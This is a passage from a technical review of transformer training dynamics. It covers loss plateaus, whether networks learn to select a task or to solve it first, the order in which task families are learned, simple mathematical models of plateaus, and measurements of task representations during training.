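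Good attention is not enough if the rest of the network cannot use it. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a network to fill in missing entries in a matrix. During the plateau, it copied the visible entries and filled the gaps with zeros. Inserting the final attention weights into a checkpoint from the plateau barely changed the error on the missing entries, which went from 0.2236 to 0.2246. The researchers did not train the network further after the swap, whereas the later experiment gave the other layers time to adapt to the correct attention.

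*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to suggest how such a dependence can produce a sudden jump. At first, attention spreads evenly over the sequence, which dilutes the signal from the relevant token, so the weights that process that token learn slowly. As these weights improve, attending to the token becomes more useful, and better attention in turn speeds up the weights' learning. Both the weights and the attention change throughout the plateau, but the loss falls sharply only once each is good enough to help the other.

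A selector and the solvers could depend on each other in the same way. Either could form gradually during a plateau and barely affect the loss until the other had formed too. The loss curve would look much the same in either case.

### Selection, solving or something both need

*Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates two possible causes of the plateau more directly, using pictures of objects that vary in six properties, such as colour and shape. In each prompt, the labels depend on just one property. The network has to work out which one from the examples (task selection) and read that property from the new picture (part of solving the task).

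The researchers used probes to measure how well the network identified the active property and how well it read the properties of the picture. In the hardest version, where the labels attached to each value also varied between prompts, information about the active property increased as the network's answers improved, but information about the picture's properties fell below its level in the untrained network. Across versions of varying difficulty, plateaus were longer when the probes found less information about the picture's properties. Three methods of improving the network's reading of the pictures also shortened the plateaus.

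These results suggest that the bottleneck was reading the input, not selection. But the link is not entirely clear, because in the hardest version the answers improved even though the score for reading the pictures stayed below its starting value. The probe may have missed information that the network used in another form.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test in an unlabelled mixture. Its sequences came from cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A lookup table sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers created 256 tables and used one for each sequence. The network had to infer the active table from the earlier rows, so each table was a separate task.

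The plateau grew longer as the rows became wider. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. The researchers then biased its attention towards the three relevant cells in the previous row, without telling it which table was active. The plateau shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row width. Changing the number of tables did not affect the plateau's length.

The network needs the three relevant cells both to infer the table from earlier rows and to apply it to the current one, so the jump in this experiment seems to happen when the network learns something that both steps require. If choosing among the tables were the bottleneck, the number of tables would probably matter, and help with attention alone should not have removed the plateau.

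However, the end of this plateau marks only the start of learning. Baherwani and colleagues placed it at the first step where the loss fell below 1.3, and random guessing among four colours gives a loss of 1.39. A network could pass this threshold long before it could reliably infer the active table. The result rules out table selection as the main cause of the initial delay, but it does not show when selection became accurate.

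In the earlier version of Kim and colleagues' work, networks left the plateau long before they learned decision trees, which are functions that reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. A network trained only on decision trees left the plateau after 4,300 steps and learned them after 16,000. A network trained on nine function families left the plateau after only 1,800 steps but took 22,000 to learn decision trees. Both networks saw the same number of decision-tree sequences per step, so a shortage of data cannot explain the delay.

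In the mixture of linear and quadratic regression, the jump came after the network could already tell the two families apart. At that point, it learned to find the particular function from the examples. For linear regression, this is both the lower level of task selection and most of what solving the task requires. Because selecting and solving are largely the same computation here, a jump in the loss cannot show which one the network learned.

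## Loss curves: the order in which task families are learned

Loss and accuracy curves can also show which task family a network learns first. Families that improve together may share a selector, while improvement at different times would suggest that the network checks the examples separately for each family. But the order also depends on how hard each family is, which components the families share, whether learning one family makes another learnable, and how much of the training data each family supplies. A family with more data contributes more to each weight update.

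### Difficulty

A network trained on a mixture of task families can learn one family before another that takes less time to learn alone. Kim and colleagues found that networks trained on one family at a time learned quadratic regression but did not leave the plateau on size-2 parity within a million steps. Networks trained on all six families learned size-2 parity before quadratic regression.

Other evidence on learning order comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value. With a modulus of 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. Researchers train a network on some pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. The network usually memorises the training pairs early, and its accuracy on the other pairs jumps thousands of steps later, a pattern known as grokking. Because the training loss is already close to zero by then, researchers use test accuracy to determine the order of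 learning.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained transformers on one operation at a time, five times each. On average, the models generalised after 35,200 steps on multiplication and 50,800 on addition. However, the spread across multiplication runs was about 17,500 steps, larger than the difference between the two averages.

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on several operations together. Each operation had its own output layer, or head, and all the other layers were shared. The table gives the step at which test accuracy first reached 90% in some of the runs with three operations. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, and the seed fixes a run's random choices.

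| Weight decay | Seed | x · y | x² + y² | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 1.0 | 137 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| 1.0 | 2024 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 62,100 | 62,400 | 62,300 |
| 0.3 | 137 | 51,900 | 53,600 | 53,300 |
| 0.3 | 2024 | 47,800 | 47,800 | 47,800 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 159,000 | 165,800 | 162,900 |
| 0.1 | 137 | 225,300 | 232,400 | 227,500 |
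| 0.1 | 2024 | 149,300 | 145,900 | 149,200 |

The first row has the widest gaps of any run. A follow-up paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026), cites only those three numbers and lists them in a way that suggests addition was learned first, but in the individual runs multiplication was learned first.

With a weight decay of 1.0, all three seeds gave the same order, although the gap between learning the first and last operations ranged from 1,600 to 12,600 steps. The order was less stable with weaker weight decay. Across all 15 runs with some weight decay, the networks learned multiplication before both other operations in 11, but followed the order multiplication, sum of squares, addition in only six. Multiplication seems somewhat easier for these networks, but the order of the other two operations depends on the settings and the seed.

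### Shared components

Addition and multiplication work best with different arrangements of the same numbers. Networks that learn modular addition typically represent each number by waves of a few frequencies, as if placing the numbers around a circle. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. Multiplication therefore has the same circular structure, but with the nonzero numbers ordered by exponent.

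Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested what operations have in common by transferring parts between one-layer networks. They froze the embeddings (the vectors that represent the numbers) from a network trained on one operation and trained the rest of the network on another. Embeddings from addition sped up learning of subtraction and vice versa, but embeddings from either hindered multiplication. When they instead froze everything between the embeddings and the output weights, addition and multiplication helped each other. The two operations may therefore share much of an algorithm but need different representations of the numbers.

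Furuta and colleagues also trained networks on several operations at once. A network trained only on the polynomial a² + ab + b² did not generalise from 30% of the possible pairs and needed about 80%. When the polynomial was mixed with a² + b² and (a + b)², 30% was enough. By contrast, networks trained on addition, subtraction or multiplication alone generalised from 30% of the pairs, but a network trained on all three needed more.

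In that mixture, multiplication improved more slowly than addition and subtraction, whereas it usually came first in Xu's networks, so its place in the order is not fixed. One possible reason for the difference is that addition and subtraction favour similar embeddings, which conflicted with the ones multiplication favours. The networks also differed in depth and in how they produced their answers, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

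Training one network on several operations can also slow the learning of each. In Xu's experiments with a weight decay of 1.0, networks trained on one operation generalised within 5,000 steps. Networks trained on both addition and multiplication took about 13,000 steps to generalise on each, and including the sum of squares as a third operation raised the average for addition to about 21,000. Kim and colleagues found instead that mixtures shorten the plateau, but that plateau is a different kind of delay. Their networks received new sequences at every step, while Xu's had to move from a memorised solution to a general one.

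Even when two operations share a component, the simpler one may not be learned first. Because x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, a network could build the sum of squares from addition and multiplication. Xu looked for signs of this by nudging the weights in the directions training was changing them most and recording which inputs were affected. For the sum of squares, the share of this response at the main frequency used for addition was 0.09 in a network trained only on the sum of squares and 0.20 in the three-operation network. This suggests some reuse, yet the three-operation network generalised on the sum of squares 5,700 steps before it did on addition. Part of the machinery for addition may have formed by then, but the comparison doesn't show when the shared part formed.

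### Prerequisites

A model may also have to learn one task family before it can learn another. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gave an early practical definition of a prerequisite. Skill A is a prerequisite for skill B if a model needs no more data in total to learn B from an even mixture of A and B data than from B data alone.

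One test used chains of statements such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y", where finding the value of b takes three steps. A language model trained on an even mixture of questions about the first, second and third variables reached the target loss on the third in 35.9% fewer training steps than a model trained only on the third.

This definition measures whether extra data helps, not whether B logically requires A. In three-digit addition, Chen and colleagues found that a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when half of the data was about the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be worked out without the tens. Two skills can also be prerequisites for each other, in which case the definition gives no order. This is probably true of most of Kim and colleagues' families, since adding another family usually shortened the plateau.

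Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the digits of the answer in order from the thousands to the ones, whereas people start with the ones and carry to the left. The networks learned in this order even when they had to write the answer backwards, starting with the ones.

The researchers explain this by how much each input digit helps to predict the answer. A large hundreds digit in one of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so it helps to predict the thousands digit straight away. A single ones digit doesn't help to predict the last digit of the total, because the other three numbers could make it any digit. The ones digit becomes informative once the network also represents how much the ones column carries.

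To test this account, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The lower digits then stayed close to chance for hundreds of thousands of steps. The same happened when they kept the correct digit but did not train the network to predict it, so noise from random answers was not the main cause. In this task, correlations in the data determine which digits the network must learn first, and that order differs from the one in the textbook procedure.

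Prerequisites also do not reliably predict the order in language models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested combined tasks such as putting a verb into its *-ing* form and then into capitals. The combined task reached the accuracy threshold before at least one of its components in 22 of 76 cases, and no earlier than any of them in the other 54. Because the models had to work out each task from examples, a low score on a component could mean either that the model could not perform it or that it did not recognise which task the examples showed.

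### Labelled and hidden tasks

The joint training experiments on modular arithmetic show the order in which networks learn to solve the tasks, but not when they learn to tell which task is active. Xu's networks received two numbers and produced an answer from every head, so they never had to choose an operation. Furuta and colleagues labelled the task by placing a symbol for the operation between the two numbers. A network trained with such labels might become accurate at multiplication first, yet take much longer to learn to recognise multiplication from examples, or never learn to.

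In *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), each sequence contained up to 32 examples of a function z = ax + by modulo 29, and the network had to predict each z without seeing a or b, the numbers that define the task. There are 29 × 29 = 841 such functions. One example usually leaves 29 of them possible, and a second usually leaves only one.

A six-layer network first learned to handle new inputs for the functions in its training set. It learned to solve functions outside that set later, and only when trained on at least 256 functions. He et al. suggest that the network matches the examples to a memorised list when trained on fewer functions, and calculates the coefficients when trained on more. With 256 functions, accuracy on unseen functions rose and later fell, probably because the two methods competed. A two-layer network went straight from memorising to solving unseen functions.

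This is evidence about how selection within a family changes, but it doesn't show the order in which different families are learned. All the functions belong to one family, and the researchers designed the training data so that the network would learn them at the same pace. Each batch contained every training function equally often, with the same inputs for each. When they drew batches at random instead, the network could not learn any of the functions.

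They also chose the functions in groups of four that shared coefficients, such as (2, 3), (2, 8), (5, 3) and (5, 8). *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses a similar scheme for the same hidden functions, varying one coefficient at a time so that the network can build on what it has already learned.

Kim and colleagues' unlabelled mixture is more informative about the order in which families are learned. On average, networks trained on all six families learned linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression at the same time. A shared selector could produce this result, and so could a shared solver, since all three families require the network to find a set of linear weights.

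### Stages within a single task

An accuracy curve is more informative when it is split into parts. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) does this with Alchemy, a benchmark based on a game in which potions transform stones. Each round has its own set of rules, called a chemistry. Eight stones sit at the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along an edge in one direction. The potions come in three opposite pairs, one for each axis of the cube.

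The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with about two million parameters. Each prompt showed the effects of two of the three potion pairs and ended with a question about a potion from the missing pair. Without that pair, the cube splits into two unconnected halves of four stones each, and the correct answer is always in the half that doesn't contain the starting stone. The network chose its answer from the 108 stones possible across all chemistries.

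Saha and colleagues defined three events:

- **A:** the answer is one of the eight stones in the current chemistry.
- **B:** the answer is in the correct half of the cube.
- **C:** the answer is exactly right.

An exactly right answer is always in the correct half, and any answer in the correct half is one of the eight stones. The overall accuracy is therefore a product:

P[C] = P[A] × P[B | A] × P[C | A and B]

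The table works this out for some idealised stages.

| What the network does | P[A] | P[B given A] | P[C given A and B] | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all 108 stones | 0.074 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| Guesses among the eight stones | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Finds the right stone in each half, but guesses the half | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Solves the task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trained networks went through these stages in roughly this order. They restricted their answers to the current chemistry between about epochs 20 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). P[C | A and B] then rose until about epoch 240, while P[B | A] stayed near or below one half. The networks learned to choose the correct half last, between about epochs 220 and 320.

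A shortcut that Saha and colleagues call adjacency bias explains how a network could find the exact stone within the correct half before it could find the half. Each stone has a reward value of −3, −1, +1 or +15, and these values follow a fixed pattern on the cube. For example, the three neighbours of the +15 stone always have a value of +1. If the starting stone is +15, a network can narrow the answer down to three stones from the reward values alone.

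Two of those three neighbours are in the wrong half, and the third is the correct answer. A network that guesses evenly among them therefore has P[B | A] = 1/3. When it picks the correct half, its answer is always right, so P[C | A and B] = 1. This explains the order of the stages and the temporary dip in P[B | A] below one half. The shortcut is less precise for starting stones with a value of −1 or +1, because four stones have suitable reward values, and the networks did learn those cases more slowly.

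The researchers checked this explanation by hiding the starting stone's reward value when they tested each checkpoint. The order of the last two stages reversed, and the dip disappeared. Since they changed only the test prompts, the same checkpoints gave two different orders. The curves therefore reflect both which clue the network relies on at each point and which abilities it has acquired.

In the first stage, the network uses the prompt to narrow down its answers before it can solve the problem. This resembles a simple form of task selection, but all eight stones appear in the prompt, so the network could do it by copying, without working out any rules. Alchemy is also one structured task family whose chemistries all share the cube and the reward pattern, so it cannot show when a network learns to tell families apart. It does show that parts of a solution can form at different times.

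Saha and colleagues trained 54 networks with different seeds and settings. All completed the first two stages, but only about 7% completed the third. The detailed curves therefore come from a small number of successful runs, the earliest to succeed for each seed. In a harder version of the task, where the prompt showed only the results of five potions in a row and the question was about a single potion, the later stages reversed in some failed runs.

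### Accuracy thresholds

The apparent order also depends on what level of accuracy counts as learned. In Alchemy, the correct half would count as learned before training began if the threshold were 50%, because random guessing reaches that level. With the 95% threshold that Saha and colleagues used to time the stages, the correct half is learned last.

When two families improve at almost the same time, a small change in the threshold could reverse their order. In Xu's networks with only addition and multiplication, multiplication led by an average of 67 to 200 steps at four of the five weight decay settings, and addition led by an average of 866 steps at the weakest setting. The reported steps are all multiples of 100, so some of these leads are no larger than the measurement precision.

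Thresholds do not cause the sudden jumps, at least in modular arithmetic. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of jump in a learning algorithm that is not a neural network. Its test loss, which has no threshold, stayed flat for about the first eight rounds of training and then fell sharply. Features useful for the task developed gradually during those rounds, so the exact time of the jump does not show when learning began.

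The order in which tasks are learned can depend on whether the threshold is a fixed accuracy or a fraction of each model's best score. Liu and colleagues ranked tasks by when language models first reached 80% accuracy, and the rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81. The agreement fell substantially when they used a relative threshold instead. A weak model whose accuracy on a task never exceeds 10% can reach most of its best score very early, although it has barely learned the task.

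## Mathematical models of plateaus and learning order

A plateau may occur because the transformer is slow to learn which task is active, because it is slow to learn how to solve the tasks, or because learning each depends on the other. Loss curves alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but simple mathematical models can help by showing what curve each one would produce.

### A selector multiplied by a solver

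Suppose that a correct answer requires a selector of strength a, which recognises the task, and a solver of strength b, which produces the answer. The output is the product ab, and the target is 1. If the task supplies a share p of the training data, its contribution to the loss is

L = p(1 − ab)² / 2

Gradient descent changes each strength in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss. With very small steps, this gives

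da/dt = pb(1 − ab)

db/dt = pa(1 − ab)

The selector therefore grows at a rate proportional to the solver's strength, and the solver grows at a rate proportional to the selector's strength. While both are weak, both grow slowly.

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b makes their right-hand sides equal. This means that a² and b² grow at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant throughout training. If a and b start out equal, they remain equal. The product u = ab then follows

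du/dt = 2pu(1 − u)

This is the equation for logistic growth, which produces an S-shaped curve. Starting from u₀, the product reaches one half at time

t½ = (1/2p) ln((1 − u₀)/u₀)

For u₀ = 0.001, the logarithm is about 6.9, so the half-time is 4.3 for a task with p = 0.8 and 17.3 for a task with p = 0.2, in units that depend on the learning rate.

The common task takes 2.9 units to go from u = 0.001 to u = 0.1, when its loss is still 81% of the starting value. It takes another 2.7 units to reach u = 0.9, when only 1% of the loss remains. A weaker starting strength prolongs only the plateau: if u₀ is one in a million, the half-time doubles to 8.6 units, but going from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.7.

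The model also predicts that a network learns common tasks first. When the common task is half learned, u for the rare task is only about 0.006.

The selector and solver form together if they start with equal strength. If the selector starts strong and the solver weak, nearly all the growth has to come from the solver. Because the timing depends on the assumed starting strengths, the model can't predict whether selection comes first.

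### When the selector is shared or already learned

If the selector is fixed at full strength (a = 1), the solver follows db/dt = p(1 − b). It grows fastest at the start, so there is no plateau. For the rare task, the half-time falls from 17.3 to about 3.5.

Two tasks can also share a selector while each has its own solver. The selector then receives a push from both:

da/dt = p₁b₁(1 − ab₁) + p₂b₂(1 − ab₂)

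With the same two tasks and all three strengths starting at about 0.032, a numerical solution gives half-times of about 4.1 for the common task and 6 for the rare one, compared with 4.3 and 17.3 for separate selectors. The rare task speeds up much more because training on the common task has built most of the selector by the time the rare task needs it.

Training on a mixture with a shared selector is still slower than training on a single task with all the data. If two tasks each supply half of the sequences, their half-time is 4.9 with a shared selector and 6.9 with separate ones, compared with 3.5 for a single task that supplies every sequence. Kim and colleagues found that mixtures shortened the plateau even with the same total number of sequences per step, so a shared selector of this simple kind cannot explain their result on its own.

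### Limits of the two-factor model

The equations come from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. In the paper's version, a and b are the strengths of one input-output pattern in two successive layers, and learning time is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength in the data.

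The names "selector" and "solver" for the two factors are only illustrative. A real selector must respond differently to different prompts, but the factor *a* changes only during training. The model also cannot represent choosing the wrong solver, hedging between families, or falling back on a no-context function.

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs were uncorrelated and that the starting weights kept the patterns from interacting. Their formula was still a reasonable approximation for a linear network started from small random weights and for a nonlinear network trained on the same task. They warn that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

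In a transformer, the factors may not grow together even if they all start small. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model with tiny starting weights. In the first stage of training, two other weight matrices grow while the query and key weights, which control where attention goes, stay close to zero.

### Learning tasks in parallel or one after another

If each task has its own two factors, a network learns the tasks independently and in parallel, so a task that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern, which they call the domino effect, in a two-layer network without attention. They trained it on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rare task, and made rapid progress on it only after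 finishing the common one.

Their explanation is based on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They compared three optimisers in an idealised model where each task corresponds to a separate direction in the space of weights:

- **SGD** (stochastic gradient descent) adds the tasks' gradients together. The rare task makes progress from the start, but slowly, and its learning time grows roughly as 1/p.
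- **SignGD** uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and changes every weight by the same amount. The common task determines almost all the signs until the network has learned it. The rare task then gets full-sized steps, so its learning time is never much more than twice that of the common task.
- **Adam**, the usual optimiser for transformers, gives results between the other two.

The domino model describes the extreme case where each task is much more common than the next. The network learns the tasks one after another and spends the same time t₀ on each, so it finishes the nth task at time nt₀. The rival account builds on the quanta model of Eric Michaud and colleagues, which treats a network's knowledge as a set of separate skills. It assumes that the network learns all the skills in parallel, and that the time to learn each one is proportional to 1/p, where p is the skill's frequency.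 If frequencies fall as 1/n², the time from the start of training to the end of the tenth task is 10 times that for the first task in the domino model and 100 times in the parallel one.

The two models also predict how quickly the total loss falls. With the same task frequencies, ten times as much training lowers the loss about tenfold in the domino model and about threefold in the parallel one. Liu and colleagues tested such predictions by training networks with one hidden layer on 500 sparse parity tasks. They varied how steeply the task frequencies fell and tried several settings of Adam. With the best settings, the loss tended to fall at a rate between the two predictions.

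A domino pattern can come from dependencies between tasks as well as from unequal task frequencies. In another experiment, a network learned the parity of two input bits, the parity of two others, and the parity of all four, with each task equally frequent. It began to learn the four-bit task just after it had mastered both two-bit tasks. When the researchers replaced the four-bit task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned that task much later.

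In a third experiment, networks had to square two numbers, but the second number was zero in 99% of the training examples. Across 100 random starts, a standard network clearly learned to square the first number before the second. A network with separate weights for the two numbers did not show this pattern. If a network learns one task only after another, the tasks may therefore be competing for the same weights, but the delay doesn't show whether those weights belong to a selector or to the solvers.

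### Linear attention

Linear attention is attention without the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1. Omitting the softmax makes the training equations much easier to solve. The factors that multiply are actual weights in the network, unlike those in the selector-solver illustration.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, studied one layer of linear attention trained on linear regression. In its simplest form, the prediction for a query x is

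ŷ = Σ v (β · k)(q · x)

The sum runs over the attention heads. As in the model of Kwon and colleagues, β is the average of input times output over the examples, which gives a rough estimate of the task's weights. Each head has a learned value weight v, key vector k and query vector q, and it contributes nothing until all three have grown.

Many theoretical studies merge the key and query weights into one matrix, which leaves two factors. With small starting weights, the loss then has one plateau and one sudden drop. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, derived the two-factor equations for a similar model, including the constant difference of squares and the logistic curve. Each independent direction of the input has its own pair of factors. The time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of the input's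 variance in that direction, so the network learns high-variance directions much sooner.

Real transformers keep the key and query weights separate. Zhang and colleagues found that with separate weights, the loss falls in several steps as training moves from one saddle point to the next. At a saddle point, the loss is flat, but moving the weights in some direction would still lower it. At each drop, one head learns one more direction of the input, starting with the one of highest variance.

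In one example, the four directions had variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For long prompts, the theory predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because learning each direction lowers the loss by that direction's variance. A network stopped on the third plateau would do regression using only the two directions with the most variance.

All of these drops occur within a single task family, so a loss curve with several drops is not evidence that a network is learning one family after another.

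The size of the starting weights affects the plateau's length more with three factors than with two. Early in training, each factor's growth depends on the product of the other two, so halving all the starting weights roughly doubles the plateau's length. In the two-factor model, halving them only adds a fixed amount of time. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, which disappeared with the largest weights they tried.

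They also found that a head's value weight is a close analogue of a shared selector. A head can contain several pairs of key and query vectors, but a single value weight multiplies them all. Once the first pair has made this weight grow, the head's other pairs learn with little or no plateau. With eight input directions, the loss had eight plateaus when each head had one pair, four clear ones with two pairs, and two with four pairs. Unlike a selector, the value weight doesn't choose between tasks, because it is the same for every prompt.

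### Mixtures in linear attention

Linear attention cannot select a family the way the Bayes mixture predictor does. For a given set of inputs, its output is a linear function of the task's weights, so its squared error is at most quadratic in those weights. If the weights average zero across the mixture, the training data therefore affects learning only through the variances and covariances of the weights. *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) derives training equations with this property.

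For example, in the mixture that Panwar and colleagues used, the first weight is either 3 or −3. If the two families are equally common, this weight has an average of 0 and a variance of 9. Linear attention would follow the same average training path if the weight came from a single normal distribution with the same average and variance, so the training signal would contain no information that there were two families.

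Kwon and colleagues used this simplification to analyze two overlapping families. In an equal mixture, directions that both families use vary in every sequence, while directions that only one uses vary in half of them. Shared directions therefore have twice the variance in the pooled data, and their weights initially grow at twice the relative rate. This is a version of the rule that networks learn common tasks first.

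The value weight is the scaling factor that then speeds up the remaining directions. For two families with four shared directions and eight that only one family uses, the formula predicts a main plateau about 15% shorter than for a single family with all twelve. If the families share no directions, it predicts no reduction.

In this theory, the families share a set of directions in the space of task weights, not a mechanism for telling families apart.

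### Tests in transformers

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) tested the predicted effect of a task's frequency, p, on learning time in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. Their model gives each task its own pair of factors, so learning time should be proportional to 1/p. They first tested it on a two-layer network without attention. They fitted one constant to a network trained on a single parity task, and the model then predicted roughly when a network trained on five tasks would start to learn each one. The five-task network took longer than predicted to finish learning because some of its neurons learned more slowly than others.

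They then trained a transformer with one block, using SGD with momentum. The fifth task in the mixture was about 21 times rarer than the first. The time each task took to reach 5% of its full strength followed the 1/p rule. But the input included a label naming the active task, so the transformer never had to identify the task from examples. The choice of optimiser also favoured this result, because Liu and colleagues expect the 1/p rule for SGD but not for Adam.

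Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on web text and gave more weight to words that the model predicted badly. Training sped up the most when they did this for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. This fits their idea that rare skills lag behind, but words can also be predicted badly because they are unpredictable, and the experiment did not identify any individual skills. They did not test the domino model on a transformer with separate, known tasks.

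The predictions about steps in the loss also hold with ordinary attention, at least in a small model. Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax in their one-layer network and again found one drop in the loss with merged key and query weights and several with separate ones. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) supports this theoretically by showing that results on how linear attention trains can carry over to softmax attention when prompts are long. These tests did not involve separate task families. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, the link between saddle-to-saddle learning and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in larger transformers.

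In the most relevant test, Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on an unlabelled mixture of equal shares of linear regression with ten weights and sparse regression with only five of them. The plateau ended when the network learned sparse regression, and the loss on linear regression fell shortly afterwards. The theory predicts this order because both families use those five weights. But sparse regression also has fewer weights to find, so the network might have learned it first even without any benefit from sharing. A mixture of two equally large, partly overlapping families would better distinguish these explanations.

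None of these experiments measured the strengths of a selector and a solver separately, so they do not test the central assumption of the two-factor illustration, that the two strengths multiply. One test would be to start training a network with a working selector and untrained solvers. If the strengths do multiply, most of the plateau should disappear.

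## Task representations measured during training

Researchers can look for a selector more directly by examining a network's activations at checkpoints. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for a network trained on an unlabelled mixture of four task families. They concluded that the network learns to represent the active family at the same time as it learns to solve that family's tasks.

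### A mixture of four sparse regressions

In this experiment, the researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of 20 examples. Each input is a list of 16 random numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The 16 positions divide into four groups of four, which the researchers call bases. For each sequence, a program picks one of the four bases with equal probability, draws four random weights for it, and sets the other 12 weights to zero. Each basis is a task family, and each set of weights is a task.

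The way the error falls as the number of examples grows shows whether the network has inferred the basis. With no examples, the best guess is zero, which gives an average squared error of 4. Suppose that a method then chooses the smallest weights that fit the examples. If there is no noise, its average error after n examples is

- 4 − n if it knows the four positions (up to n = 4)
- 4 − n/4 if it treats all 16 weights as unknown (up to n = 16)

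After four examples, the error is 0 in one case and 3 in the other.

A network can't quite match the better curve, because it has to infer the basis from the same examples. Each basis has four adjustable weights, so even a wrong basis can usually fit four examples exactly. The fifth example is the first that can rule out the wrong ones. Earlier examples give weaker evidence. For instance, a large output counts against a basis whose four inputs are all small.

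Lasso falls between the two extremes. It uses the fact that most weights are zero, but not that only four of the 1,820 possible groups of four positions ever occur.

### One basis splits off, then the others

Han and colleagues compared these error curves with the activations in the network's fifth layer and found three phases. They plotted the activations with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and tries to keep similar ones close together.

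| Phase | Fifth-layer activations | Regression method |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | The bases overlap | Similar to Lasso over all 16 weights |
| Around epoch 20 | Basis 1 is separate, and the other three overlap | Beginning to switch to four-weight regression |
| End of training | All four bases are separate | Close to the ideal four-weight regression |

The error for basis 1 dropped abruptly at about epoch 10. The errors for the other three bases fell together in two smaller steps, at about epochs 10 and 40. Their first step may have occurred because a network that can detect basis 1 can also detect its absence, which leaves 12 possible positions instead of 16. The same formula then gives an error of about 2.7 after four examples, instead of 3. As in the potion experiments of Saha and colleagues, the network learned coarse distinctions before fine ones.

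The researchers then used activation patching to test whether these activations affected the answers. They averaged the fifth-layer activations over many prompts from one basis and added the average to the activation in a run on another prompt. The weights differ between prompts, so averaging should remove most of the information about them and keep the information about the shared basis.

At epoch 20, patching between basis 1 and any other basis sharply increased the error, while patching among the other three bases slightly lowered it or had no effect. By the end of training, patching in an average from any wrong basis raised the error considerably, and patching in an average from the correct basis lowered it more than it had at epoch 20.

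The patches at epoch 20 did no harm, which shows that adding a foreign vector does not in itself disrupt the network. However, Han and colleagues measured only the error on the original task. A higher error means the network moved away from the correct answer, but not necessarily that it carried out the regression for the inserted basis.

### Whether the two abilities emerged together

Han and colleagues use "task encoding" to mean the separation of the activations, and "task decoding" to mean the use of a different method for each basis. The network seemed to have two methods when its activations formed two clusters, and four when they formed four. Han and colleagues conclude from this match that encoding and decoding emerge simultaneously and probably depend on each other. They also found that the two rise together across checkpoints of a language model, though more gradually.

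The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether basis 1 became recognisable shortly before or shortly after its error fell at epoch 10. The plots come from epochs 5, 20 and 100, and the patching tests from epoch 20 and the end of training.

A separate score gives a more continuous record. For each prompt, the researchers found the ten prompts with the most similar activations and checked whether the most common basis among them was the correct one. This score rose as the error fell, so any delay between the two changes was probably short, but the score doesn't show which came first.

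Patching also cannot detect an encoding that forms before the network can use it, because a patch changes the answer only if later layers already respond to the inserted information. Patching at epoch 20 could not show whether the network already had a separate method for basis 2, because basis 2 had no distinct activation that could trigger that method.

The mixture also makes early selection unlikely. All four bases have the same no-context function, so recognising the basis doesn't lower the loss until the network can estimate weights from the examples. This is compatible with the earlier recognition that Kim and colleagues found for families with different no-context functions, because selection could form when it first improves the predictions.

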